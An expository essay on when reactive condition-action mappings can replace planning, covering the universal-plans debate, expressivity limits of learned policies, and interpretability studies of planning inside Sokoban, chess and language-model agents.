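which is memoryless, because $m$ is part of what the agent observes. It can do everything a finite-state controller can. For this reason, methods for finding memoryless policies can also find policies with a small memory, though a store with $k$ possible contents multiplies both the number of observations and the number of actions by $k$.

A robot can store information in its own position. For example, a robot that passes a sign before a 50-step corridor could walk along the left-hand wall if the sign points left and along the right-hand wall otherwise. At the end, it would turn towards whichever wall it is touching.

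However, the trace has to preserve the information the agent needs. Suppose the agent in the three-cell corridor is a robot that always faces the way it last moved. On its way out, it faces right in both the second and third cells, but it needs to choose "left" in the second, where the actions are reversed, and "right" in the third. Its heading doesn't distinguish the two cells. If it instead had an arm that it swung towards the side it had last *chosen*, it could choose the other side each time and would leave after three steps.

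An agent can store more in marks on its surroundings than in its body, since every place can have its own mark. Suppose a robot in a maze meets two junctions that look alike, and the way out is east from one and west from the other. At a junction without a pebble, it drops one and goes east. At a junction with a pebble, it goes west. If going east leads it back to the same junction, the pebble shows that it has already tried that direction. The rule is deterministic and needs no memory inside the robot, but the pebbles must stay where they were dropped.

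An agent can also avoid needing memory by moving in ways that make its observations less ambiguous. Two junctions might look the same to a robot coming from the south, while a robot coming from the north would see a window at one of them. If the robot always approaches from the north, it can tell the junctions apart from its current observation alone.

Whether the wall-hugging robot counts as reactive depends on where we draw its boundary. Its controller has no memory, but the controller and body together carry information about the sign down the whole corridor. An observer who saw the final turn but didn't record which wall the robot had followed would conclude that it had remembered the sign. An experimenter could locate the memory by pushing the robot to the opposite wall halfway down the corridor. The wall-hugger would then turn the wrong way at the end, whereas a robot that had stored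 the direction internally would still turn correctly.

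## When can a mapping replace planning, and what does it cost?

If an agent sees the full state of its task, a table that maps each state to an action can work as well as the best possible planner. Whether the table is a practical replacement for planning depends largely on how hard it is to fill in and whether it fits in the agent's memory.

### Planning as a process

Oliver Sourbut's *Deliberation Everywhere* breaks deliberation into three operations: proposing candidates, promoting some over others by some criterion, and acting on the result. A reaction is the limiting case with only one candidate, so there is nothing to promote. For example, a thermostat doesn't consider alternative actions, and neither does a Venus flytrap when it snaps shut.

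Another of Sourbut's examples of a reaction is a single step of gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network. The step moves in the direction that reduces the error fastest, without trying any others. Natural selection tries many variants and keeps what works, so it counts as deliberation. He thinks it uses far more resources than gradient descent for comparable results, because its proposals are little better than random. A reaction can therefore do better than a deliberation if its one candidate is good enough.

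Sourbut admits that his definition makes everything a deliberator of a degenerate kind, even a rock, whose only candidate action is what it would do anyway. Under the definition, a model-free learner that looks up a stored value for each of four moves and takes the highest is also deliberating in a basic way. Few people would call such a learner a planner, since planning requires comparing candidates by their predicted consequences.

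### Planning in advance

An engineer can replace the planner in the robot that heads for its charging point with a list of condition-action rules, such as "at square 57, go left". To make the list, the engineer writes 0 on the charger's square of the floor plan, 1 on every square from which the robot can reach it in one move, 2 on the squares one move further out, and so on. For each square, the engineer then stores a move to a square with a lower number. On a 20-by-20 grid the list has at most 400 entries, and the robot no longer needs the map. If someone moves the charger, the engineer has to redo the numbering and the rules.

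According to the lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, a designer using the "situated automata" approach specifies the agent in a logical language, and a compiler turns the specification into a digital machine that responds within a provable time limit. All the reasoning takes place before the agent starts to act. That reasoning is still hard, since compiling even simple specifications is equivalent to an NP-complete problem.

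Whether advance planning is worthwhile depends on how many situations the planner has to cover. At one second per situation, it can cover the 400 squares in under seven minutes. With 30 yes-or-no features that can occur in any combination, there are $2^{30}$ situations. The same planner would need 34 years to cover them, and would spend most of that time on situations the agent would never encounter.

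### The dispute over universal plans

A classical planner produces a sequence of actions, which is of little use if somebody interferes halfway through. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a robot should instead have a rule for every situation that might arise. He called this a universal plan and argued that it compactly represents every classical plan. The environment's behaviour determines which part of the universal plan the robot carries out.

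For example, suppose a robot hand has to put block A on block B, and follows the first rule that applies:

1. If A is on B, do nothing.
2. If holding A and B is clear, put A on B.
3. If holding any block, put it on the table.
4. If something is on B, pick up the top block of that stack.
5. If something is on A, pick up the top block of that stack.
6. Otherwise, pick up A.

If a child knocks A off B, the robot starts again from the resulting arrangement, and if the child clears B, the robot skips that step. These six rules cover all 58,941,091 possible arrangements of ten blocks.

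Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that more complex domains would generally need exponentially larger tables. He was willing to ignore the work of filling them in. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ contexts, and a table that chooses among four actions needs two bits for each context.

| Yes-or-no features | Contexts | Storage for four actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 256 bytes |
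| 20 | About 1 million | 262 kilobytes |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | 268 megabytes |
| 50 | About $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 281 terabytes |
| 100 | About $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | About $3 \times 10^{29}$ bytes |

Ginsberg concluded that an agent needs to do some inference at run time. It has to look, then think, and only then leap.

According to Jonsson and Bäckström's *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Ginsberg based this on a counting argument. With two actions there are $2^{2^n}$ possible tables but fewer than $2^{L+1}$ programs of up to $L$ bits. If $n = 30$, programs of up to a million bits can reproduce only a vanishingly small share of the tables. Schoppers's defence relied largely on the structure of planning problems, which means that a robot rarely needs an arbitrary table. The rules for the blocks illustrate this.

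Counting alone also can't settle the matter, because a short planning program, like the "interpreter" of Orseau and colleagues, can replace any table it could fill in. It is hard to find a version that is both short and fast.

The argument ran through four articles in *AI Magazine* Vol. 10 No. 4 (1989): Ginsberg's article, replies by David Chapman and Schoppers, and Ginsberg's answer to both. Ginsberg had noted that Schoppers seemed to expect completely accurate universal plans, while others, including Chapman and his colleague Philip Agre, conceded that only approximations would be available. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman denied that Ginsberg's objection applied to systems like Pengi, a program he and Agre had written to play an arcade game. He described a similar program, Blockhead, that efficiently solved the "fruitcake problem", which Ginsberg had argued was infeasible for universal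 plans. One program can't refute a general claim about how tables grow, but Blockhead shows that an agent can choose its actions without classical planning or a stored table.

Jonsson and Bäckström later made the disagreement precise by asking whether universal plans can be both small, meaning that their size grows only polynomially with the problem, and fast, meaning that each decision takes polynomial time. They showed that no such plans can satisfy even a weak requirement to find solutions wherever they exist, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Dropping either condition makes the task trivial. A huge table allows a quick lookup, and a short program can search for a plan every time it needs an action, though such a program is really a planner that technically counts as a universal plan.

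So a small, fast mapping is possible only for tasks with helpful structure. It also depends on how good the behaviour must be. Suppose a cleaning robot looks after 30 rooms, any of which might contain rubbish. The rule "clean this room if it needs it, then go to the next" works well and uses one feature at a time. But if the robot has to take the shortest route through just the rooms with rubbish, it faces a version of the travelling salesman problem, for which no known method is always both fast and optimal.

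### Simple worlds with complicated policies

One might hope that a simple world would at least have a simple best policy. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a task in which this fails badly. The state is a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions:

$$f(s, 0) = 2s \bmod 1, \qquad f(s, 1) = 2s + 2^{-H} \bmod 1.$$

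Here "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part, and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. In binary, doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the first digit after the point is 1, minus a small penalty if it takes action 1.

Suppose $H = 4$ and the state is 0.10100. Action 0 leads to 0.0100 and action 1 to 0.0101. The extra 1 moves to the front over the next three steps and then earns a reward. If the fifth digit had already been 1, the agent would have done better to take action 0. The best policy is to take action 1 exactly when digit $H + 1$ is 0.

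As $s$ increases from 0 to 1, that digit changes back and forth, so the policy has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, while the graph of each action's effect has at most three pieces. The policy has 2,048 pieces when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $2 \times 10^{15}$ when $\gamma = 0.98$. Dong and colleagues prove that the number of pieces needed to get even 92% of the best possible reward grows exponentially with $H$. The width of a neural network with a fixed number of layers would therefore also have to grow exponentially with $H$.

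The policy is still simple for a machine that can read binary digits, which needs only the one-line rule "check digit $H + 1$". A network that repeated the planning calculation over $H$ layers could also represent the values of the actions, but Dong and colleagues found such networks hard to train even on a toy task.

An agent can also plan a few steps ahead and use stored values for the rest. If it plans $k$ steps, the stored function needs only $2^{H-k+1}$ pieces, but comparing every sequence of actions multiplies the running time by $2^k$. For $H = 10$:

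| Steps planned | Pieces stored | Running time, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,048 | 1 |
| 3 | 256 | 8 |
| 5 | 64 | 32 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |

The product of the last two columns is always 2,048, so halving the agent's storage doubles the time it needs. Better search methods can improve on this.

To check that their task wasn't unusual, Dong and colleagues generated worlds at random, with a horizon of 10 steps and at most four pieces per action. In 8.6% of 1,000 such worlds, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. With a generator designed to produce more fluctuation, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of worlds. They trained networks on a world from the second generator, where the best policy had 765 pieces. A model-free learner didn't get close to the best reward, even with 16,384 hidden units and a million runs, but it did when it also planned three steps ahead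 with a learned model.

However, they did not find a realistic task that needed this. Planning four steps ahead helped considerably with a simulated humanoid robot but little with simpler bodies. On several other standard tasks, a large enough network without planning eventually matched the best known performance, although planning got there with less data. The world can also be more complicated than the policy, as with a thermostat, which works well without any model of the weather.

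*Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) gives the more optimistic result that deep networks can represent the values of actions without the "curse of dimensionality", in which network size grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. This needn't conflict with the result of Dong and colleagues, who study a problem where the state has one dimension and the policies grow with the horizon.

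### Which planning problems fit in a network?

The structure that Schoppers appealed to can be measured. In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) studied networks, such as transformers and graph neural networks, that take in a set of objects, the relations between them and a goal, and return the next action. A network's depth is its number of layers, and its breadth is the largest number of objects it can relate at once.

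Mao and colleagues turn a backward search into a network. To clear block B, for instance, the search finds block A on top of it, makes clearing A the new subgoal, and continues up the stack. Each layer of the network can carry out one step, so the network's depth depends on the length of the chain of subgoals. Its breadth depends on how many finished subgoals the search must keep satisfied while it works on the next.

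| Task | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper (a robot moves balls between rooms) | Constant | Constant |
| Logistics, Rover, Elevator | Constant | Grows with the number of objects |
| Blocks World | Constant | Grows with the number of objects |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes around a warehouse) | Grows | Grows |

Sokoban is hard because free space is limited and a badly placed box can block everything else. Mao and colleagues think a network of fixed size is unlikely to solve it in general. For the other tasks, they prove only that networks of certain sizes are sufficient, and smaller ones might also work.

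Their experiments fit the theory well. In one, networks learned to move goods between fewer than 10 cities and were then tested on more. A three-layer network succeeded every time with 10 cities, but only 30% of the time with 30 cities and 23% with 50. A network whose depth increased with the number of cities, up to 11 layers, succeeded every time.

A network that is too shallow can also solve a task but take more moves than necessary. In Blocks World, every network cleared the required block, because moving random blocks to the table works eventually. With 50 blocks, the three-layer network took 15.7 moves on average, while one whose depth grew with the number of blocks took 3.5.

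The six rules for stacking A on B also hide computation time. They stay the same length for any number of blocks, but finding "the top block of that stack" takes longer when the stack is taller.

### Chess without search

A chess program can't rely on a literal table because there are too many positions to list. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could replace the table. They used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the probability of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion moves, or about 8,864 days of planning in advance. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates from the position and the move.

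The network plays by scoring every legal move once and choosing the best, without working out any replies. It is still a basic deliberator in Sourbut's sense, since it compares about 30 candidates. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to predict Stockfish's move directly from the position, which is closer to a pure reaction. In a comparison of smaller networks, the move-predicting network solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles and the move-scoring network solved 83.3%. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, because each position provides a training example for every legal move when the network learns scores, but only one when it learns the best move.

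The large network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

Against other programs on Lichess its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings of people and programs may not be comparable, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also held a tournament between programs, which shows how much search is still worth:

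| Player | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| The transformer, and Stockfish as its teacher | 2299 | 2711 |

In each row, the player that uses search is rated between 400 and 500 points higher. By the usual rating formula, it would score over 90% in a match against the other. The first two rows compare the same network with and without search, but the last row compares two different programs.

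Two of the network's weaknesses come from its lack of memory. It can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which would make the game a draw. And when it is winning easily, many moves score near 100%, so it may switch from one winning plan to another and sometimes fail to win. To address this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation matched. The games on Lichess therefore involved some search.

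*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes transformers built to play well rather than to imitate a search engine. Ruoss and colleagues report that those of comparable size outperform their own network with less computation because of chess-specific adaptations. The best rating without search is therefore probably well above 2299, and the size of the remaining gap depends on how much effort goes into the network. These results don't show whether such networks do something like search internally.

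### What a policy for many goals must contain

A chess planner needs to know how the pieces move. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a mapping that replaces a planner must contain the same kind of knowledge if the agent can achieve enough different multi-step goals.

Their agent is a policy that takes in a goal as well as the history. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach this state, then take that action", or a choice between such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

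- the world has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current one;
- the probabilities of what each action leads to never change;
- every state can be reached from every other, and there are at least two actions;
- the agent's policy is deterministic;
- for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's probability of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible.

Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can query the policy with different goals can then compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

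$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. Someone asks it to push ten times and lets it choose between two goals, "the door opens at least 7 times" and "the door opens at most 6 times". The first has a probability of 0.65, so a robot that always makes the best choice picks it. If the goals change to "at least 8 times" and "at most 7 times", the robot should switch to the second, because the first now has a probability of 0.38. An observer who sees both choices can infer that a push opens the door between about 65% and 74% of the time.

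With more subgoals, the observer can ask finer questions. For an event with a probability of 1/2, the largest possible error is:

| Depth of goals ($n$) | Agent at least 90% as good as the best | Agent at least 10% as good as the best |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Even a rather poor agent must therefore contain an accurate model if it maintains this level of success on very long tasks. Rare events are an exception. If $P = 0.01$, $n = 101$ and the agent is 90% as good as the best, the error bound is about 0.015. This is larger than the event's probability, so the agent may contain almost no information about the event.

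Agents that only have to achieve immediate results don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal it has to achieve with its next action, even though its policy puts no limits on the probability of any particular outcome. The agent's choice might show which of two levers is more likely to open a door, but not whether the better one works 1% or 99% of the time.

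They tested their method on a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records let it handle longer goals. It always failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which suggests that good average performance may be enough in a small world like this one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model.

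Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model. But the theorem doesn't apply to Brooks's robots, because they didn't have to achieve a wide range of goals on request. It also doesn't apply to a table of turns that leads to one charging point.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a mapping that handles many goals. A policy that takes in a goal could be an enormous table, with an entry for every combination of goal and history. The theorem shows that if the table is good enough, its entries together contain the probabilities of what each action leads to. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A mapping that handles many long-term goals can therefore work without planning, but it must contain the knowledge that a planner would use.

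"World model" here means an estimate of these probabilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and much else, and the theorem doesn't imply that a capable agent contains any of those.

### Combining rules with plans

Many designers don't choose between the two. In the 1990s, Nils Nilsson proposed teleo-reactive programs, which are lists of condition-action rules ordered by a goal. The condition of the first rule is the goal itself. Each rule below it has an action that should normally bring about the condition of some rule higher up. A program for reaching a charger might be:

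1. If at the charger, stop.
2. If facing the charger, drive forward.
3. If the charger is in view, turn towards it.
4. Otherwise, explore.

The robot checks the list continuously and acts on the first rule whose condition holds. If someone turns it around, it drops back to a lower rule, and if someone carries it to the charger, it stops. In a teleo-reactive program, a rule's position indicates how close the robot is to its goal. Steels's vehicles also follow an ordered list, but theirs starts with the most urgent rule, which is to avoid obstacles.

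At run time the robot is only reacting, because it never compares alternatives. The goal shaped the order of the rules, which might have been set by an engineer or by a planner working backwards from the goal. If someone swapped the robot's motor cables so that "forward" drove it backwards, it would keep applying the same rules.

Layered robots run a planner alongside reactive rules. The slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* describe TouringMachines, a three-layer architecture. The reactive layer has rules such as "if a kerb is close ahead and the vehicle is moving, steer away". The planning layer makes plans to achieve the agent's goals, and the modelling layer represents what other agents are doing. All three layers receive sensor data and output possible actions, so the design needs control rules to resolve conflicts. One of these rules removes a particular obstacle from the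 reactive layer's sensor data, so that the vehicle doesn't swerve away from something it has reason to approach.

Sahota (1994), in *Reactive Deliberation*, divides the work between a fast "executor" and a slower "deliberator". The executor carries out one activity at a time, such as following a path or guarding the goal, while constantly reading the sensors. The deliberator runs several modules in parallel. Each one plans an action in some detail and bids for control according to how useful the action looks, and the highest bid wins. This follows Sourbut's pattern of proposing, promoting and acting, but the robot doesn't have to stand still while the modules plan and bid.

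Sahota tested the design with radio-controlled cars that played one-on-one football on a table. His controller won 11–1 against one that switched between attack and defence on a timer. That opponent ignored the state of the game, so the result shows that responding to the situation helps, but not that planning beats a good set of rules. Sahota also built an opponent that gives a more informative comparison, because it could deliberate, but only after it had finished an action or run out of time. Each game lasted ten minutes, and he warns that chance affected the scores.

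## Do networks trained to map inputs to actions plan internally?

A trained network maps inputs to actions through many steps of arithmetic, and some of these steps might amount to working out several possible futures and choosing between them. The chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues could be doing this when it plays without search, or it could be recognising patterns, and we can't tell which from its moves alone.

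Researchers therefore look at a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. If the network plans, they should be able to read its future moves from these numbers. If they change the numbers to encode a different plan, the network should carry out that plan instead. And if it builds its plans step by step, extra computing time should improve its play.

None of this evidence is conclusive by itself. A robot that follows a stored table of turns also contains its later moves in readable form, and editing the table changes its route, but the robot never compares alternatives. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

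### A network that behaves like a planner

Most of the evidence comes from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, in which the player must push every box onto a target square and can't pull a box back after a bad push. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on four-box levels using only model-free reinforcement learning. Their design, DRC, has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The version that worked best across their tasks runs through its three layers three times before each move, and nothing in the design imitates a search procedure.

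The player sees the whole board, so in principle a memoryless policy could play perfectly. The network's memory is useful mainly for storing unfinished calculations.

Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by its effects. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra thinking time. They asked whether a definition should really exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. (A definition that requires comparing predicted consequences would exclude it, unless the network had learned to make the comparison as well.)

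Their network did well on all three counts. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for a network with a built-in module for simulating the future. When trained on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with 33.5 points worse for a smaller version with one layer and one pass. With seven boxes instead of four, the larger network's success rate fell by 3.5 points and the smaller one's by 18.5. Guez and colleagues also made the network wait for up to ten steps before its first move, which raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

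The high score is weak evidence of planning, because a standard feedforward network with no memory solved 96% of the same levels. The benefit of waiting is more interesting, but it shows only that the network hadn't finished calculating, not that the calculation compared different futures. Bush and colleagues point out that complex learned heuristics might also produce behaviour that looks like planning.

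### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC network and looked in its activations for the direction in which the player will next push a box off each square, if ever, and the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if ever. They used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of activations for each possible answer. Each probe had five possible answers (four directions or never) and used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, so it had 160 weights. The small size matters because a large probe might work out the route itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the board instead of the activations.

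When the probes' predictions were drawn as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, the network first marked an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the obvious route was blocked. When the experimenters held the player still for five steps, the decoded plan steadily became a better match for what the player later did.

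They then built 400 levels with a short and a long route, half for the player and half for a box. The network normally took the short route. To change its plan, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. Doing this in the third layer made the player walk the long way and solve the level in 98.8% of cases, and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The 27.8% is an average over five random patterns with very different results, so some random patterns also sent the player the long way.

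In a harder test, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*) changed the network's plan at individual steps of difficult standard levels and checked whether the next action changed accordingly. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*) did not use probes. They found that individual channels, each consisting of one number per square, already represented movement in a particular direction, and they changed those channels directly.

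| Study | What the experimenters changed | Intended change followed | At least one alternative direction worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Direction of a box, by probe | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Direction of the player, by probe | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Box channels | Not reported | 86.3% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Player channels | Not reported | 53.2% |

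The second row is a reason not to rely on probes alone. The probe predicted the player's path fairly well, but changing what it read rarely changed the player's next action. The 2025 paper suggests this happened because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, and because the player channels affect the next action only when the player isn't pushing a box.

The large difference between 49.3% and 82.5% has another cause. Changing a box's direction often had no effect if the new direction would have trapped the box, for example against a wall it later had to leave. When the experimenters made a plan worse and then stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better one. Neither result would occur if the network were just following a stored list of moves.

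The 2024 paper also helps to explain why waiting improves play. The player sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward, and the network seems to have learned to do this to gain computing time. Most loops began in the first five steps of a level, and making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early loops. The decoded plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during loops, compared with 1.37 at similar times outside them. Versions trained with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving waited more and walked in loops less, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant.

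### Does the network compare routes?

A network could hold a plan and revise it without comparing it with another plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that their network didn't search by comparing plans. They found no sign that it held several plans at once, and they couldn't decode a value for each plan. The amount of waiting that helped the network on a level was also unrelated to how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine there.

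The 2025 paper gives a different account because it traces how the network's weights build the plan. Of the 96 channels, 59 represent paths. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

A route grows because a high value for "right" at one square raises the value for "right" at the next square to the right. Other weights extend routes backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, and the same weights carry these back along the route, erasing its last few steps. Where two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

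In a level with two equally good routes for one box, both routes were active at first, and one displaced the other within two steps. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. This is fairly direct evidence that the network considers competing routes and has a mechanism for choosing between them.

A shorter route tends to win because it joins up sooner, not because the mechanism scores routes by length. If every route grows by one square per pass from each end, a route of 6 squares is complete after three passes and one of 10 squares after five. By then, the shorter route may already have suppressed the longer one. The researchers used this weakness to make the network take the longer of two paths.

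If planning means generating several candidates and comparing their predicted consequences, the Sokoban network probably plans. It represents where pushes lead, drops routes that run into obstacles and favours those that reach a target. The race between routes is arguably not a comparison, but it has the same effect as one in most levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues make the stronger claim that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", meaning a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They interpret the values in the path channels as something like estimates of how good each action is. This part of their argument is less convincing than the evidence for plans, because they acknowledge that these values leave out the penalty for each step, which was part of the training reward.

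Planning also doesn't make the network an agent under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition. Its knowledge of what a push does is stored in its frozen weights. If someone changed the game so that pushing a box to the right moved it to the left, the network would presumably keep planning routes for the old game. It can adapt to a moved target only because its input includes the targets.

Most of these results come from one type of network and one game. The 2025 paper found the same mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starting points. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a feedforward Sokoban network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

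In 2024, Jenner and colleagues also found signs of look-ahead in a chess network from Leela Chess Zero, although Bush and colleagues note that Jenner's team didn't investigate a wider capacity to plan. Look-ahead isn't enough to show planning, because a network might represent how the game is likely to continue after one move without comparing this with what would follow another.

### A language model in a maze

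Language models learn mostly from text, so it is less obvious where in the network to look for a plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 300 grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, ranging from completely open ones to mazes with a single route. The model received the whole grid as text, wrote out some reasoning and chose one move at a time. It attempted each grid ten times.

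On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were best moves on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. The figure was 100% on open grids and 66.6% in the mazes. The result on open grids is weak evidence about planning, since the rule "reduce the distance to the goal" always gives a best move there. The model did worst in the mazes, where that rule fails.

The researchers then altered the grids without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, swapping rows with columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance. This is evidence against simple habits such as a preference for moving right, but a rule based on the goal's position would also pass the test.

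In a test with keys, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked the way. When the researchers removed the door, so that the key had no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

The paper conjectures that an association between keys and progress in games, learned in training, sometimes interferes with the goal in the prompt. This resembles a habit, since the key triggers a response that no longer serves a purpose. But the prompt also explained at some length how to use keys and doors, which may account for part of the attraction to keys.

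A bad move can also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues try to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). As Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method, it first estimates a model's abilities in controlled settings, then calculates the best behaviour possible with those abilities. Suppose a task requires three measurements and a model gets 90% of single measurements right. If it fully used this ability, it would succeed about 73% of the time, so a 50% success rate would suggest that it didn't. According to the 2026 evaluation, Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in language models was measurably distinct from performance and generalised across tasks.

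The 2026 evaluation left out a setting in which fog hid squares the player hadn't yet come near, because the models did so poorly in it. Both GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier model, backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. GPT-OSS-20B had the information it needed, a record of all its earlier positions and moves, but it acted much as if it didn't. Its written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step from its current position.

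### What the language model's activations contain

To find out what GPT-OSS-20B represents about the grid, researchers trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe got only 39.1% of squares right, while a nonlinear one with 1,024 hidden units got 75.7%. The nonlinear probe usually placed the player and the goal within about two squares of their true positions but was poor at finding walls. After the model had written its reasoning, overall accuracy dropped from about 75% to 60%.

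These decoded maps let the researchers judge the model's moves by its own apparent beliefs. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were best moves on the decoded map. The paper concludes that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This figure should be compared with a baseline of between 25% and 50%, the share of moves that would count as best on a map unrelated to the model's beliefs, since usually one or two of the four moves are best. Of the moves that looked like mistakes on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were best moves on the real grid, depending on its size. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were best on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. The probe therefore seems to miss some of what the model uses to choose. Allowing several possible positions for the player and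 the goal improved the fit, but it also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. Its best result for getting all of the next five moves right was 7.3%, from activations before the reasoning. Routes tend to continue in the same direction, so guessing each move at random, which would succeed 0.1% of the time, is too low a baseline. If the player keeps its direction on 70% of steps, picking one direction at random and repeating it five times would succeed $0.25 \times 0.7^4 \approx 6\%$ of the time. There is therefore good evidence that the model represents its next move, but only weak evidence that it represents a longer plan.

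The researchers also tried to change the model's move by taking activations from a grid in which the player or the goal was somewhere else and copying them into the model's run on the original grid. Copying them at a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs. Copying them at every layer always changed it, but that is much like showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't reveal where a plan might be. In Sokoban, by contrast, changing a few numbers in one layer could redirect the player for a whole level.

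### Objections to reading goals from networks

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they object to tests of both activations and behaviour. One of their objections to behavioural tests is that the usual causal models assume a single agent in an otherwise passive world. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing or might be bad at following a smell. The computation needed to solve such problems exactly grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

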